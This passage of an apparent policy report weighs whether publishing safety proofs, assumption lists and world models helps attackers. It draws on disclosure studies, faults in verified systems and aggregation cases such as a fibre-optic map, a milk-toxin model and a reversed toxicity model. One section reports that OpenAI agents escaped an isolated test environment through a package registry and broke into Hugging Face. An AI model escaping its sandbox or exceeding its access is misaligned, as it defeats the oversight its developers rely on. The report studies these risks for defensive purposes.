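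Bilge and Dumitras cite market prices of $5,000 to $250,000 for a new secret flaw, which gives a rough idea of what such knowledge is worth. Publishing a flaw gives that knowledge away, but it also destroys much of its value because defenders can start work on a fix.

### Full and limited disclosure

Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared telling everyone about a vulnerability with telling the vendor first. This is closer to a real developer's choice than whether to publish at all. They used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion-detection systems at 960 firms in 2006 and 2007. Bhattacharya's summary of the paper describes separate models for how fast attacks spread, how likely a firm was to suffer its first attack on a given day, and how many attacks there were.

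Under full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more firms than under limited disclosure, and a firm not yet attacked was more likely to be attacked on any given day. But the total number of attacks was about the same under both policies, because attacks on fully disclosed flaws also ended sooner. In an article for LSE Business Review, the two researchers explain that attackers abandon a flaw once it stops working. They take the earlier end of these attacks as a sign that full disclosure also speeds up countermeasures, and they don't conclude that limited disclosure is better.

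Damage can change even when the total number of attacks doesn't. If 1,000 attacks were spread across 125 firms instead of 100 (invented figures), each firm would face fewer attacks on average, but 25 more firms would be attacked. This would increase the total damage if the first successful attack on a firm does most of the harm. The alerts don't show which attacks succeeded, so the study doesn't establish whether the damage changed.

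The result for total volume is also somewhat fragile. *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2013), an earlier analysis of alerts from 960 clients of a security company, found that immediate disclosure slightly reduced the number of attacks. Both papers found that attacks start sooner and reach more targets after immediate disclosure. Discoverers who disclose immediately may also tend to choose different kinds of flaw from those who report privately, and statistical controls can only partly correct for that.

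### The description, the patch and the working code

A published flaw can come with a description, a patch and working attack code, each of which affects attackers differently. The economic model in Arora and colleagues' paper helps to separate them. Let $n$ be the share of machines that have the flaw, $\theta$ the share of those that are protected, $\rho$ the attacker's gain from each success, $c$ the cost of each attempt and $\kappa$ the number of attempts the attacker can make. If $C_0$ is the cost of getting working attack code, an attacker who knows about the flaw will use it when

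$$C_0<\kappa\,[\rho\,n(1-\theta)-c].$$

A description mainly increases the number of attackers who know about the flaw. Working code reduces $C_0$ to almost zero. A patch slowly raises $\theta$ as users install it, but it immediately lowers $C_0$ because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find what changed.

In this invented example, an attacker can make 1,000 attempts at 10p each and gains £1 from each success. Half of all machines have the flaw.

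| Stage | Share protected | Most the attacker would pay for the code | Cost of the code | Worth attacking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 20% | £300 | £400 | No |
| Patch just released | 40% | £200 | £150 | Yes |
| Patch widely installed | 70% | £50 | £150 | No |
| Patch widely installed and working code public | 70% | £50 | £0 | Yes |

The patch eventually makes everyone safer, but its release starts attacks. How long they last depends on how quickly people install the patch, and many organisations are slow. *Upgraded Software and Embedded Improvements* (2024) tracked server software at more than 150,000 medium and large American organisations from 2000 to 2018 and found that 57% used software with severe vulnerabilities even when secure versions were available.

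None of the attack counts isolates the effect of working code. Arora and colleagues included working code in their model, but their estimate of its effect depends on a single flaw and is indistinguishable from zero. In Bilge and Dumitras's data, the date when attack code became public is known for only four of the 18 flaws, each time within a day of disclosure. The rise in attacks after disclosure could have come from either the description or the code.

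For the control plane, an assumption list is most like a vulnerability description published without a patch. Releasing a corrected version of the software would reveal something even without a published explanation, because an attacker could compare it with the old one.

### Time to exploitation in 2025 and 2026

Attackers were already exploiting some flaws quickly in the 2000s. Bilge and Dumitras cite a study of flaws disclosed between 2000 and 2007, in which 94% of the exploits in public archives appeared within 30 days of disclosure. In their own data, 42% of the flaws that attackers eventually used were in use within 30 days of disclosure, but attackers never use most flaws.

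The best-known recent figures come from security companies. Google's Mandiant put the average time to exploitation at 63 days for 2018–19 and five days for 2023. VulnCheck studied flaws for which evidence of exploitation first emerged in the first half of 2025. It reported that attackers had exploited about 32% of them on or before the day of disclosure, up from about 24% in 2024.

The VulnCheck figure is partly evidence against the view that disclosure has become more dangerous, though people often cite such figures to support it. Attackers who exploited a flaw before its disclosure didn't learn about it from the announcement. A rising share of such cases suggests that attackers know more in advance, so an announcement may add less for them. It may still help everyone else, as it seems to have done for the 18 flaws above.

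Most of the fall to five days happened before AI agents could write working exploits reliably, so AI probably isn't the main reason for it, but AI could matter much more from now on. In 2025, Saad Ullah and colleagues tested a system of AI agents that takes the public record of a flaw, rebuilds the vulnerable software and tries to write an exploit. It succeeded for 428 of 841 recent flaws, at an average cost of $2.77 per flaw. In the model above, that brings $C_0$ close to zero for about half of the flaws, so publishing a description of one of them becomes almost equivalent to publishing working code.

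Defenders can use the same agents to test their own systems, but they still have to install patches. An attack that takes an hour to write is much more dangerous if the patch takes a month to reach users than if it takes a day.

AI agents can also exploit vulnerabilities that nobody has publicly described. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had first escaped from an isolated test environment by chaining several previously unknown vulnerabilities, according to Kang and Kim. If agents can do this cheaply, published descriptions will help attackers less, although the overall danger will be greater. No public dataset appears to separate AI's contribution to faster exploitation from other causes, such as better organised criminal groups.

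### Where verified systems fail

Verified software gives attackers fewer places to look, and the evidence suggests that most of its remaining faults lie just outside the proofs. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with machine-checked proofs that their computers coordinate correctly. By reading and testing the code, they found 16 faults, none of them in the protocols that the proofs covered. Some crashed servers or returned wrong answers, and some undermined the proof itself.

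Kang and Kim set out four conditions that must hold before a proof of safety guarantees anything about a deployed system. The 16 faults fit into them as follows:

| Condition | What can happen if it fails | Faults found in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier accepts only genuine proofs. | The system passes without a valid proof. | 2, in the verification tools |
| The underlying mathematical theory is consistent. | The theory can prove a false claim. | 0 |
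| The definitions capture what people mean by safety. | The system meets the wrong specification. | 3, in the specifications |
| The model matches the deployed system. | The system does something the model rules out. | 11, in unverified code that linked the proven part to the network, disk or operating system |

The verifier is a program, so it can have bugs, like those that AI systems found in Lean's checker. Kang and Kim suggest proving the verifier correct, keeping it small enough for people to check, or checking each proof with a second, independent verifier.

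The condition about consistency is the least worrying in practice. If a theory proved that an unsafe program was safe, some run of the program would still break the safety rule. The theory could also prove that this run broke the rule, by working through it step by step, so the theory would be inconsistent. No consistent theory of this strength can prove its own consistency. But all proofs written in the same theory share this assumption, and mathematicians have studied such theories for about a century, so an attacker learns nothing useful about this condition from a newly published proof.

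The match between the model and the deployed system is different, because each deployment has to meet that condition separately. The environment from which OpenAI's agents escaped had passed its tests. Those tests treated a package registry as a channel for downloading software, but the registry could also be made to send requests to other servers. Kang and Kim point out that a proof based on the same assumption about the registry would have been valid, and the agents would still have escaped.

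### Whether an assumption list helps attackers more than defenders

The main argument against publishing an assumption list is that it directs attackers to the places where those 16 faults were found. The usual reply, that it directs defenders there too, is only partly right. Outside researchers, customers and the makers of connected products gain from publication, but the developer wrote the list and learns nothing from its release.

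A simple race shows how much depends on those outsiders. If attackers find weaknesses at a steady rate $a$ and defenders at a rate $b$, the chance that attackers find a particular weakness first is $a/(a+b)$. Before publication, suppose that attackers work at a rate of 1 a year and the developer at 4, so attackers have a 20% chance of getting there first. Publishing the list makes attackers five times as fast and leaves the developer's rate unchanged. The result depends on how much outside defenders contribute:

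| Rate added by outside defenders | Chance that attackers find the weakness first |
|---|---|
| 0 | 56% |
| 6 | 33% |
| 16 | 20% |
| 40 | 10% |

With these invented numbers, publication helps only if outsiders add at least four times what the developer was already doing. Popular open-source software might attract that much attention, but an obscure product probably wouldn't.

The developer can reduce the risk of publishing its list of assumptions by first looking for faults behind each one. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that focuses on the boundary between verified and unverified code, and it could automatically detect 13 of the 16 faults they had found. If the developer ran similar tests and fixed the faults before publishing, the list would point attackers to places where most of the faults were already gone. Such tests won't catch everything, as the three undetected faults show.

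Attackers may also gain less from the list than the idea of a race implies. Published work has reported since 2017 that verified systems tend to fail at their edges, so a competent attacker would start there anyway. The list helps them only where it identifies an edge that is hard to find from the product and its manuals.

Customers, by contrast, may depend on the list of assumptions. If the control plane's proof assumes that identities are issued correctly, an administrator who doesn't know this may leave the service that issues them poorly protected. The guarantee would then fail because the developer had kept one of its conditions secret. For the control plane, the best policy is probably to test the assumptions, fix any problems the tests find, and then publish every assumption that customers must satisfy.

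Nobody seems to have counted attacks on verified systems before and after the release of an assumption list. There may be too few such systems in everyday use for a count to be informative.

### What carries over to biology and chemistry

Some lessons from software apply directly to the screening system, because its developer can patch the screen. Some DNA companies may be slow to install a correction, although there are far fewer of them than server operators and the developer could contact each one. A correction could also reveal the gap to anyone who has both versions, so the developer should limit who can obtain the software itself.

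The 18 zero-day flaws are a poor guide to how often attackers would already have the biological information in the world model before it was published. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* points out that software flaws are in constant supply and that finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery. Attackers would therefore probably have an unpublished biological result less often than an unpublished software flaw, so publishing the biological result would add more.

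Defence is also harder where the weakness is physical. The same paper gives the example of drones attacking an oil facility. A drone can approach from many directions and hit many points, so there is no single gap to close, and when the paper appeared in 2020 there was no cheap and effective defence. How hard it is to prevent a chemical attack depends on the ingredients it requires. A regulator can restrict the sale of an ingredient that few people have reason to buy, which works somewhat like a patch, but restricting one with many ordinary uses is much more disruptive.

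Biology also lacks the record of attacks that makes the software studies possible. Suppose publishing a document doubled the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack from 0.1% to 0.2%. The chance of seeing no attack in 20 years would be about 98% without publication and 96% with it. Twenty years without an attack would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether publication had doubled the risk. Smaller incidents and failed attempts might give more data, but the people behind them may differ from those who could cause a catastrophe.

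Mitra and Ransbotham ask whether a scientist who finds a way to create a deadly disease should publish it. They think the answer should depend partly on whether defenders are already overburdened and on who would suffer, since poorer or less sophisticated groups may bear more of the harm. Both considerations matter more in biology. Health agencies can do little with a new warning in the middle of an epidemic, and a country that can't make or buy a vaccine gains little from research that helps others develop one.

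Their main finding is also much less reassuring outside software. Full disclosure made attacks start and end sooner, but the total number stayed about the same. A company can often recover from an early attack and be better protected against later ones. But if the first attack could kill thousands of people, making it happen sooner is a serious harm even if the total number of attacks doesn't change.

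## Cases where combining public facts created new risk

Each of those attack records concerns a flaw that somebody had announced. A safety proof could also raise the risk by aggregation, which means combining facts that are public or separately harmless into something that enables more than each did alone. Checking a provenance table one row at a time will miss this. Adding up what each document leaks will also miss it, because two documents that reveal nothing separately can reveal a secret together. No trials seem to isolate the effect of aggregation, so most of the evidence comes from a few disputes over what to publish.

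### A discovery already in print

Published papers can together imply a discovery that nobody has made. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, called this "undiscovered public knowledge" in 1986. In his best-known example, one group of papers reported that patients with Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold makes the small blood vessels in the fingers close up, often had unusually viscous blood. Another group reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous. The two groups of researchers rarely cited each other, and Swanson found no paper that suggested fish oil as a treatment. He suggested it himself without doing an experiment. In 1989 a small controlled trial found that fish oil helped patients who had the syndrome on its own, but not those who had it because of another disease.

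Swanson's argument takes only a minute to follow, but it was hard to know which two literatures to read together. If medicine had 10,000 specialised literatures (an invented figure), there would be about 50 million pairs, and nearly all of them would yield nothing useful. A safety proof that relies on papers from two distant fields shows its readers which pair to read together.

Swanson also argued that nobody can show that a search has found everything relevant. A panel of experts can report that it found no dangerous combination of a document's claims with the literature, but it can't rule one out. But Swanson had only a good guess until the trial supported it, and an attacker who combines two literatures would also have to test the result.

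### A map of the fibre-optic network

Sean Gorman, a doctoral student at George Mason University, began mapping America's fibre-optic cables as a study in economic geography. By 2003, he and his adviser, Laurie Schintler, had mapped the network against the locations of businesses in every sector of the economy and were using mathematical formulas to find the most critical links. Blumenfeld (2003) reported in the *Washington Post* article *Dissertation Could Be Security Threat* that Gorman had found his material on the internet and that none of it was classified. A month later, George Mason University (2003) said the pair had also bought data from firms. An attacker with money could presumably have bought the same data, but might have left a record of the purchase.

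The map's main contribution was to show where different companies depended on the same cable. At a meeting with technology chiefs from large financial firms, Gorman and Schintler clicked on a cable running into a Manhattan office and brought up the names of 25 telecommunications providers. A bank that paid two of those providers to have a backup might not have known that one cut could disconnect both. The executives were surprised by how much their systems depended on one another and decided to rehearse a combined cyber and bomb attack that summer.

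Most of the people who judged the danger were responsible for protecting something on the map. Richard Clarke, until recently the White House's cyberterrorism chief, thought Gorman should collect his grade and burn the dissertation. An official at the Department of Homeland Security called the project a "cookbook". None of them appears to have estimated how long a terrorist group would have needed to draw the same map, or whether it would have wanted one. Steven Aftergood, who studied government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, told WNYC Studios that he doubted the map had revealed anything new, and that no terrorist needs a dissertation to find a vulnerable target. That is a good argument about a group that would attack anything, but it is weaker for a group that wants to do as much economic damage as possible, because that group would care which cable it attacked.

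The university kept the work in a locked laboratory and met with officials and companies to settle what the researchers could publish. Rappaport writes in *On the Map* that Gorman put the more sensitive material in a separate report. Gorman finished his doctorate in 2004 and later started a mapping company whose main clients included the Department of Homeland Security. The restriction seems to have limited the research fairly little. Schintler said the researchers were interested in how networks behave and could have used motorways or air traffic instead.

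There is no public record of an attack that drew on the map, but few people ever saw the full version, so this doesn't tell us what publication would have done. Better evidence comes from a later project, *InterTubes* (2015), in which Durairajan, Barford and colleagues mapped the country's long-distance cables using the published maps of 20 providers. Eleven of those maps lacked exact routes, so the researchers worked out the routes from public records such as agency filings and environmental impact statements. Their map has 273 cities and other nodes and 542 conduits, the pipes or trenches that carry the cables. They offered it to others through a portal run by the Department of Homeland Security, whose spokesman had welcomed the decision not to publish all of Gorman's work.

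Officials had evidently come to think that such a map did more good than harm, so at least part of the 2003 alarm looks overstated. But the 2015 map leaves out most cables within cities and doesn't link cables to particular businesses, which was what had worried the banks. It also took four years to make, according to Smithsonian magazine's *This is the First Detailed Public Map of the U.S. Internet Infrastructure*. Even if a hurried attacker could have made a rougher map in one year, a finished one would have saved most of that year.

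Defenders could use the same information. Shapiro and Siegel point out that an analysis that finds choke points also shows where they can be removed cost-effectively. Durairajan and colleagues calculated that adding cable in a few well-chosen places would make the network considerably more robust, but the choke points remain until someone pays for the cable.

### A model of an attack on the milk supply

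The case most similar to a released world model is a paper by Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University, who calculated what might happen if a terrorist put a toxin into the American milk supply. They combined published information about the toxin with information about how milk is processed and distributed to build a mathematical model. It estimated the number of victims under different assumptions, such as how soon somebody noticed the attack. In some scenarios, most of about 568,000 consumers fell ill or died.

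*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) planned to publish the paper in late May 2005 but delayed it after the Department of Health and Human Services objected. In a letter quoted in HealthDay's *Bioterrorists Could Poison Milk Supply With Botulism*, Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary, complained of "very detailed information on vulnerability nodes". Campbell, in *Dual Use Results and Scientific Journals*, counted more than 100 earlier occurrences of high-risk biological agents at PNAS, none of which had led the journal to delay, change or reject a paper. Officials met the journal's representatives on 7 June, and PNAS published the paper without substantive changes by the end of the month (Check 2005, *Bioterror paper gets online*).

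Bruce Alberts, then president of the National Academy of Sciences, explained the decision in a 2005 editorial, *Modeling attacks on the food supply*. He claimed that a Google search would find everything useful to a terrorist, and he gave two other reasons, which Reason's *Bioterrorism* reprints at length. The first was that open publication lets scientists in unexpected places correct an analysis and propose defences, such as a faster test for the toxin. The second was that it informs the public and state governments, and makes the federal government less likely to rely on secret analysis that no outsider has checked.

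Events supported the worry about unchecked secret analysis, but they also showed a weakness in the paper. One of the model's most important inputs was how much of the toxin survives when milk is heated. Clay Detlefsen of the International Dairy Foods Association says in the Institute of Medicine's *Bioterrorism and the Food Supply* (2006) that Wein's figure came from research on canned vegetables, tomato juice and soup. Two studies had used milk and found that heating gave much greater protection, but neither was public. Dairies had also quietly improved their processing since 2001. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005), Wein accepted that this improvement might lower his estimates. A model built only from public facts can therefore be badly wrong when the facts that would correct it are secret.

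Milton Leitenberg, a security researcher at the University of Maryland, thought the real scandal was that nearly everyone had argued about whether the paper was dangerous and hardly anyone about whether it was right. He and George Smith wrote in a rejoinder on the Federation of American Scientists website that three of the model's inputs could each be wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more, so the true toll might be a billionth of the estimate.

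That is the extreme case, in which all three inputs are wrong by the full amount in the same direction. If the errors were independent and each was typically a factor of 1,000, the typical combined error would be a factor of about $10^{3\sqrt{3}}$, or roughly 160,000. The model would still be nearly useless for predicting the result of a given attack. Wein and Liu had warned readers about this uncertainty. They thought they had a reasonable estimate of how many people an attack could poison, but a very poor one of how much toxin it would take.

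Alberts hoped that open criticism would improve the analysis, but this only partly happened. He wrote that he knew of scientists who planned to challenge the paper. But PNAS had already declined to print a three-page critique by Leitenberg and Smith alongside it, because the journal had no letters section and would consider only a full article. The critique appeared elsewhere, and many people who saw the newspaper coverage probably never saw it. A developer who publishes a world model to get outside scrutiny should make sure the scrutiny appears in the same place as the model.

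There is no public record of anyone attempting the attack. Leitenberg also had some evidence of what had held terrorists back. American and allied forces found journal articles about the same toxin at an al-Qaeda site in Afghanistan in December 2001. The scientist who had supplied them was unwilling to do laboratory work, and Leitenberg found no indication that the group had obtained the organism or begun experiments. More reading would probably not have solved those problems. His main concern was that exaggerated estimates attract attackers who would not otherwise have considered such weapons, and a model can have this effect even if it is wrong.

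Detlefsen agreed with much of this but still opposed publication. The dairy industry had been working on the scenario with the government since 2002, so the people defending it learned nothing new from the paper. He also thought that discussions of what terrorists already know overlook disturbed individuals who copy what they see in the news. A spokesman for the health department said the department, not the Academy, would have to deal with the consequences if Alberts was wrong.

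### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 the government went further and asked a federal court to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a journalist with no security clearance, had pieced the explanation together from public information and interviews with experts. The magazine had sent the draft to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the article for accuracy.

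*United States v. Progressive* was partly a dispute about aggregation. The magazine argued that Morland had only assembled what was already public. The government replied that some of the content was not public, and that it could restrict even public information if combining it created something that would do serious and immediate harm. In March, Judge Robert Warren temporarily forbade publication. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide and that only a country with large resources could use it. But he found concepts in it that he couldn't find in the public sources, and he thought it might help such a country avoid unworkable approaches and build a bomb sooner.

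Warren worried that the article could speed up the work of a highly skilled actor, in which case even a small chance of harm might outweigh a magazine's interest in publishing. Because he thought the article contained something new, the case never settled whether the government could suppress a compilation of purely public facts.

The ban lasted about six months. Boyd recounts that it inspired another author to publish similar information in protest. The government then gave up, and *The Progressive* printed the article that November. Hugh DeWitt, a government physicist, thought the article would have attracted little attention if the department had answered the magazine with its usual "no comment". By going to court, the government showed readers that it considered Morland's guesses worth suppressing.

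No public evidence suggests that the article helped any country build a hydrogen bomb. The evidence of harm is better for an earlier document, the Smyth Report, an unclassified history of the atomic bomb project. The American government released it in August 1945, after officials judged that it gave away nothing vital. Boyd cites the historian Michael Gordin, who considers the report perhaps the most important single source of American information for the Soviet project. Soviet research institutes received 30,000 copies in translation. Gordin argues that without the report, the Soviets would have had to write their own guidebook.

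The Smyth Report came from the government that had built the bomb, so it both organised facts and confirmed them, and those effects are hard to separate. A safety proof would have some of the same authority. Anyone can compile forty papers, but readers will trust the compilation more if a verifier has checked that the conclusion follows.

### Classification by compilation and the mosaic theory

Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, allows US officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an association or relationship that qualifies for classification and that the individual items don't reveal. This test is useful even for people the order doesn't bind, because the assessor must name the relationship a reader would learn, then check whether any one source already shows it. For example, no single provider's map would show that the 25 providers shared a cable.

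The order applies only to information that the government owns, controls or has had produced for it, so officials couldn't have used a rule like this against Gorman. Aftergood noted at the time that the only exception for private work was information about nuclear weapons. The government had relied on a law about such information against *The Progressive*. A private developer's world model of biology would usually be outside the order too, unless the government had commissioned it.

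When agencies refuse requests under the Freedom of Information Act, they make a looser argument, known as the "mosaic theory", that a document that looks harmless may be the missing piece for a hostile reader who already has the others. In the *Yale Law Journal* in 2005, the legal scholar David Pozen accepted that this is sometimes true, but found that agencies had used the argument more aggressively after the attacks of September 2001 and that courts usually deferred to them. His main objection was that nobody can disprove it. An official who doesn't have to identify the other pieces or the hostile reader can make the argument about almost any document, including one that is merely embarrassing.

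A developer could abuse the argument in the same way by withholding the control plane's entire assumption list because "somebody might combine it with something". Customers would lose information they need to keep the system safe, and nobody could show that the developer was wrong. An outside expert could check the claim if the developer specified which facts could be combined and what would result, as in the earlier example of the screening system's exact threshold.

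### A drug-discovery model in reverse

People can use a predictive model of molecules to answer questions its author hadn't thought of, which they couldn't do with the milk model or Morland's article. In 2021, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, were preparing a talk on misuse for a conference organised by a Swiss government laboratory. Their software proposed new molecules and scored them, normally rewarding predicted medical activity and penalising predicted toxicity. For the talk, the researchers made it reward predicted toxicity instead of penalising it.

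Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022) that in less than six hours the software proposed 40,000 molecules that scored above their chosen threshold. These included known nerve agents that were not in the training data and unfamiliar molecules that the software predicted to be even more toxic. The training data came from public databases, and similar software was freely available. The company had combined the two into a working system that could score molecules nobody had ever made.

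The researchers judged the danger themselves, with help from a specialist in arms control. They admitted that they had spent years trying to avoid toxicity without thinking much about misuse. They kept the molecules out of the paper and suggested that companies offer such models through an interface they can monitor. There is no public evidence of an attack based on the work.

The experiment is weaker evidence than it seems from the number 40,000. The researchers didn't make any of the molecules or assess how hard they would be to make, and an attacker who wants a nerve agent could already read about the known ones. Many of the predictions may also have been wrong. For illustration, suppose that 1% of the molecules a program screens are dangerous and that it classifies 95% of both dangerous and safe molecules correctly. Out of 10,000 molecules, it would flag 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and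 495 of the 9,900 safe ones. Only 16% of the flagged molecules would be dangerous.

If the program were right 99.9% of the time, that share would rise to 91%. The less accurate program is accurate enough for an ordinary drug company, which tests the promising candidates anyway, but the screening system's proof would need the more accurate one.

### What made the combinations matter

Completeness, ranking, quantification and a working predictive model seem to explain most of the added risk in these cases. The screening system would need nearly all four to work.

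| Case | Completeness | Ranking | Quantification | Predictive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorman's map | High, across every business sector | Yes, of critical links | Partial | Partial, for how networks fail |
| Milk-supply model | Low, because key studies were secret | Partial, of weak points in the supply chain | Yes, with enormous errors | Yes, but unreliable |
| *Progressive* article | Partial, with principles but no full design | Partial, by picking out the essential ideas | Little | No |
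| Reversed toxicity model | High for known molecules, but nothing on making them | Yes, by score | Yes, as predictions | Yes |
| Screening system's world model (hypothetical) | High enough to support a proof | Yes | Yes, with stated limits on error | Yes |

Some relationships are visible only when most of the pieces are present. A map of 20 providers allows 190 comparisons between pairs, while a map of ten allows 45, less than a quarter as many. A collection can therefore become sensitive quite suddenly as it nears completion, even though the last item looks like all the others.

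The control plane may be most exposed to the risk of readers combining its published documents with those of other projects. Its list of assumptions might be harmless alone. But ARIA's eight cybersecurity projects all have to publish their specifications and proofs, and a reader who compared them could find that several depend on the same hardware feature or encryption library. A fault there would undermine every project that relies on it. No single team can make this comparison before publication, but ARIA could.

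An attacker can use a ranking to decide what to ignore. If ten of the 542 conduits in the 2015 map mattered far more than the others (ten is an invented number), somebody choosing at random would pick one of the ten less than 2% of the time. The ranking adds no new places to the map, but it may be the most valuable thing in the document. It is also often easy to leave out. Gorman, for example, could publish his methods without a list of the most critical links.

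Numbers can change an attacker's mind about whether to begin. A reputable university's estimate of several hundred thousand victims is more persuasive than a vague idea that milk is vulnerable. The estimate can have this effect even if it is wrong, which is a reason to publish wide ranges where the evidence is poor. Accurate numbers are more useful later, when an attacker has to choose between options.

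A working predictive model is the most serious addition because it can keep producing answers after publication. An expert can list what a map or an article reveals, but nobody can do that for a model that will score any molecule a user submits. The model's provenance table would therefore have to cover its possible answers as well as the statements in the text. If the developer lets auditors query the model instead of downloading it, the developer can at least limit the number of answers and keep a record of them. Auditors would then be unable to inspect the model's workings, and Dalrymple and colleagues consider such inspection important for a strong guarantee.

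### AI systems that combine scattered facts

Swanson had to read two literatures himself, but AI systems can now do some of this work. Google introduced its AI co-scientist in February 2025, and a team at Imperial College London tested it on a question about how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. The team had spent about ten years reaching an answer that it hadn't yet published. Within two days, the system listed the same answer as its leading hypothesis. José Penadés, who led the team, later told *New Scientist* that the pieces of the answer had all been published separately and that the system had put them together.

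The result was less novel than the first reports implied, because one of the team's earlier papers contained an important part of the answer. The researchers also gave the system a well-chosen question. The case is still a fairly clear example of undiscovered public knowledge, and it suggests that an attacker with a precise question may soon need much less help from a published synthesis.

The evidence is stronger for facts about people, because a researcher can check thousands of answers. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Paleka and colleagues tested whether language models could identify the people behind anonymous online accounts. The models picked out small personal details from a user's posts and compared them with public profiles. In one test they identified up to 68% of the users, with 90% of their identifications correct, while the best older method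 found almost none. Each detail was harmless when the user posted it, and many of the users had probably relied on nobody having the time to collect them.

A success rate for identifying people doesn't carry over to toxicology, because a personal profile either matches or doesn't, while a synthesis of forty papers with conflicting measurements may look convincing and be wrong, as the milk model was. These systems still offer a partial answer to Pozen's objection. An official who claims that a document would complete a mosaic could give AI agents the other public pieces, run them many times with and without the document, and compare how often they reach the sensitive conclusion. If 60 runs in 100 succeed with the document and 58 without it, the document probably doesn't complete the mosaic. If only 5 succeed without it, the official has a good case. The official would have to run the test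 somewhere secure, because each success produces the conclusion the official wants to protect.

### Controlling data by what a model could learn from it

Most rules on sensitive biology cover particular organisms and experiments, so they can miss a dataset of individually ordinary measurements. Concern about data linking viral genetics to real-world traits, reported by Axios, has led to proposals for a different kind of rule. *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, a policy article published in *Science* in February 2026, proposes a scale of "Biosecurity Data Levels". Most biological data would stay open, with stricter access for the small share that could be used to train an AI model to predict or design dangerous properties of pathogens.

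Some evidence suggests that withholding data limits what a model can do. The developers of Evo 2, a 2025 model trained on the genomes of many kinds of organism, left out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, and the model performed poorly on those viruses. But the excluded genomes were already public, and other researchers later showed that additional training on such data could restore some of the missing ability. Withholding data is more promising for new measurements that only a few laboratories hold.

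Assigning the levels will be hard. What a model learns from one dataset depends on the others it has, so a set of measurements could be harmless until somebody publishes a complementary set. A regulator could train one model with the new dataset and one without it, then compare their predictions for a harmless trait that poses a similar problem. The difference would be an estimate of the new dataset's marginal uplift.

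A rule of this kind would also have to cover any world model fitted to restricted measurements, since its parameters would encode them.
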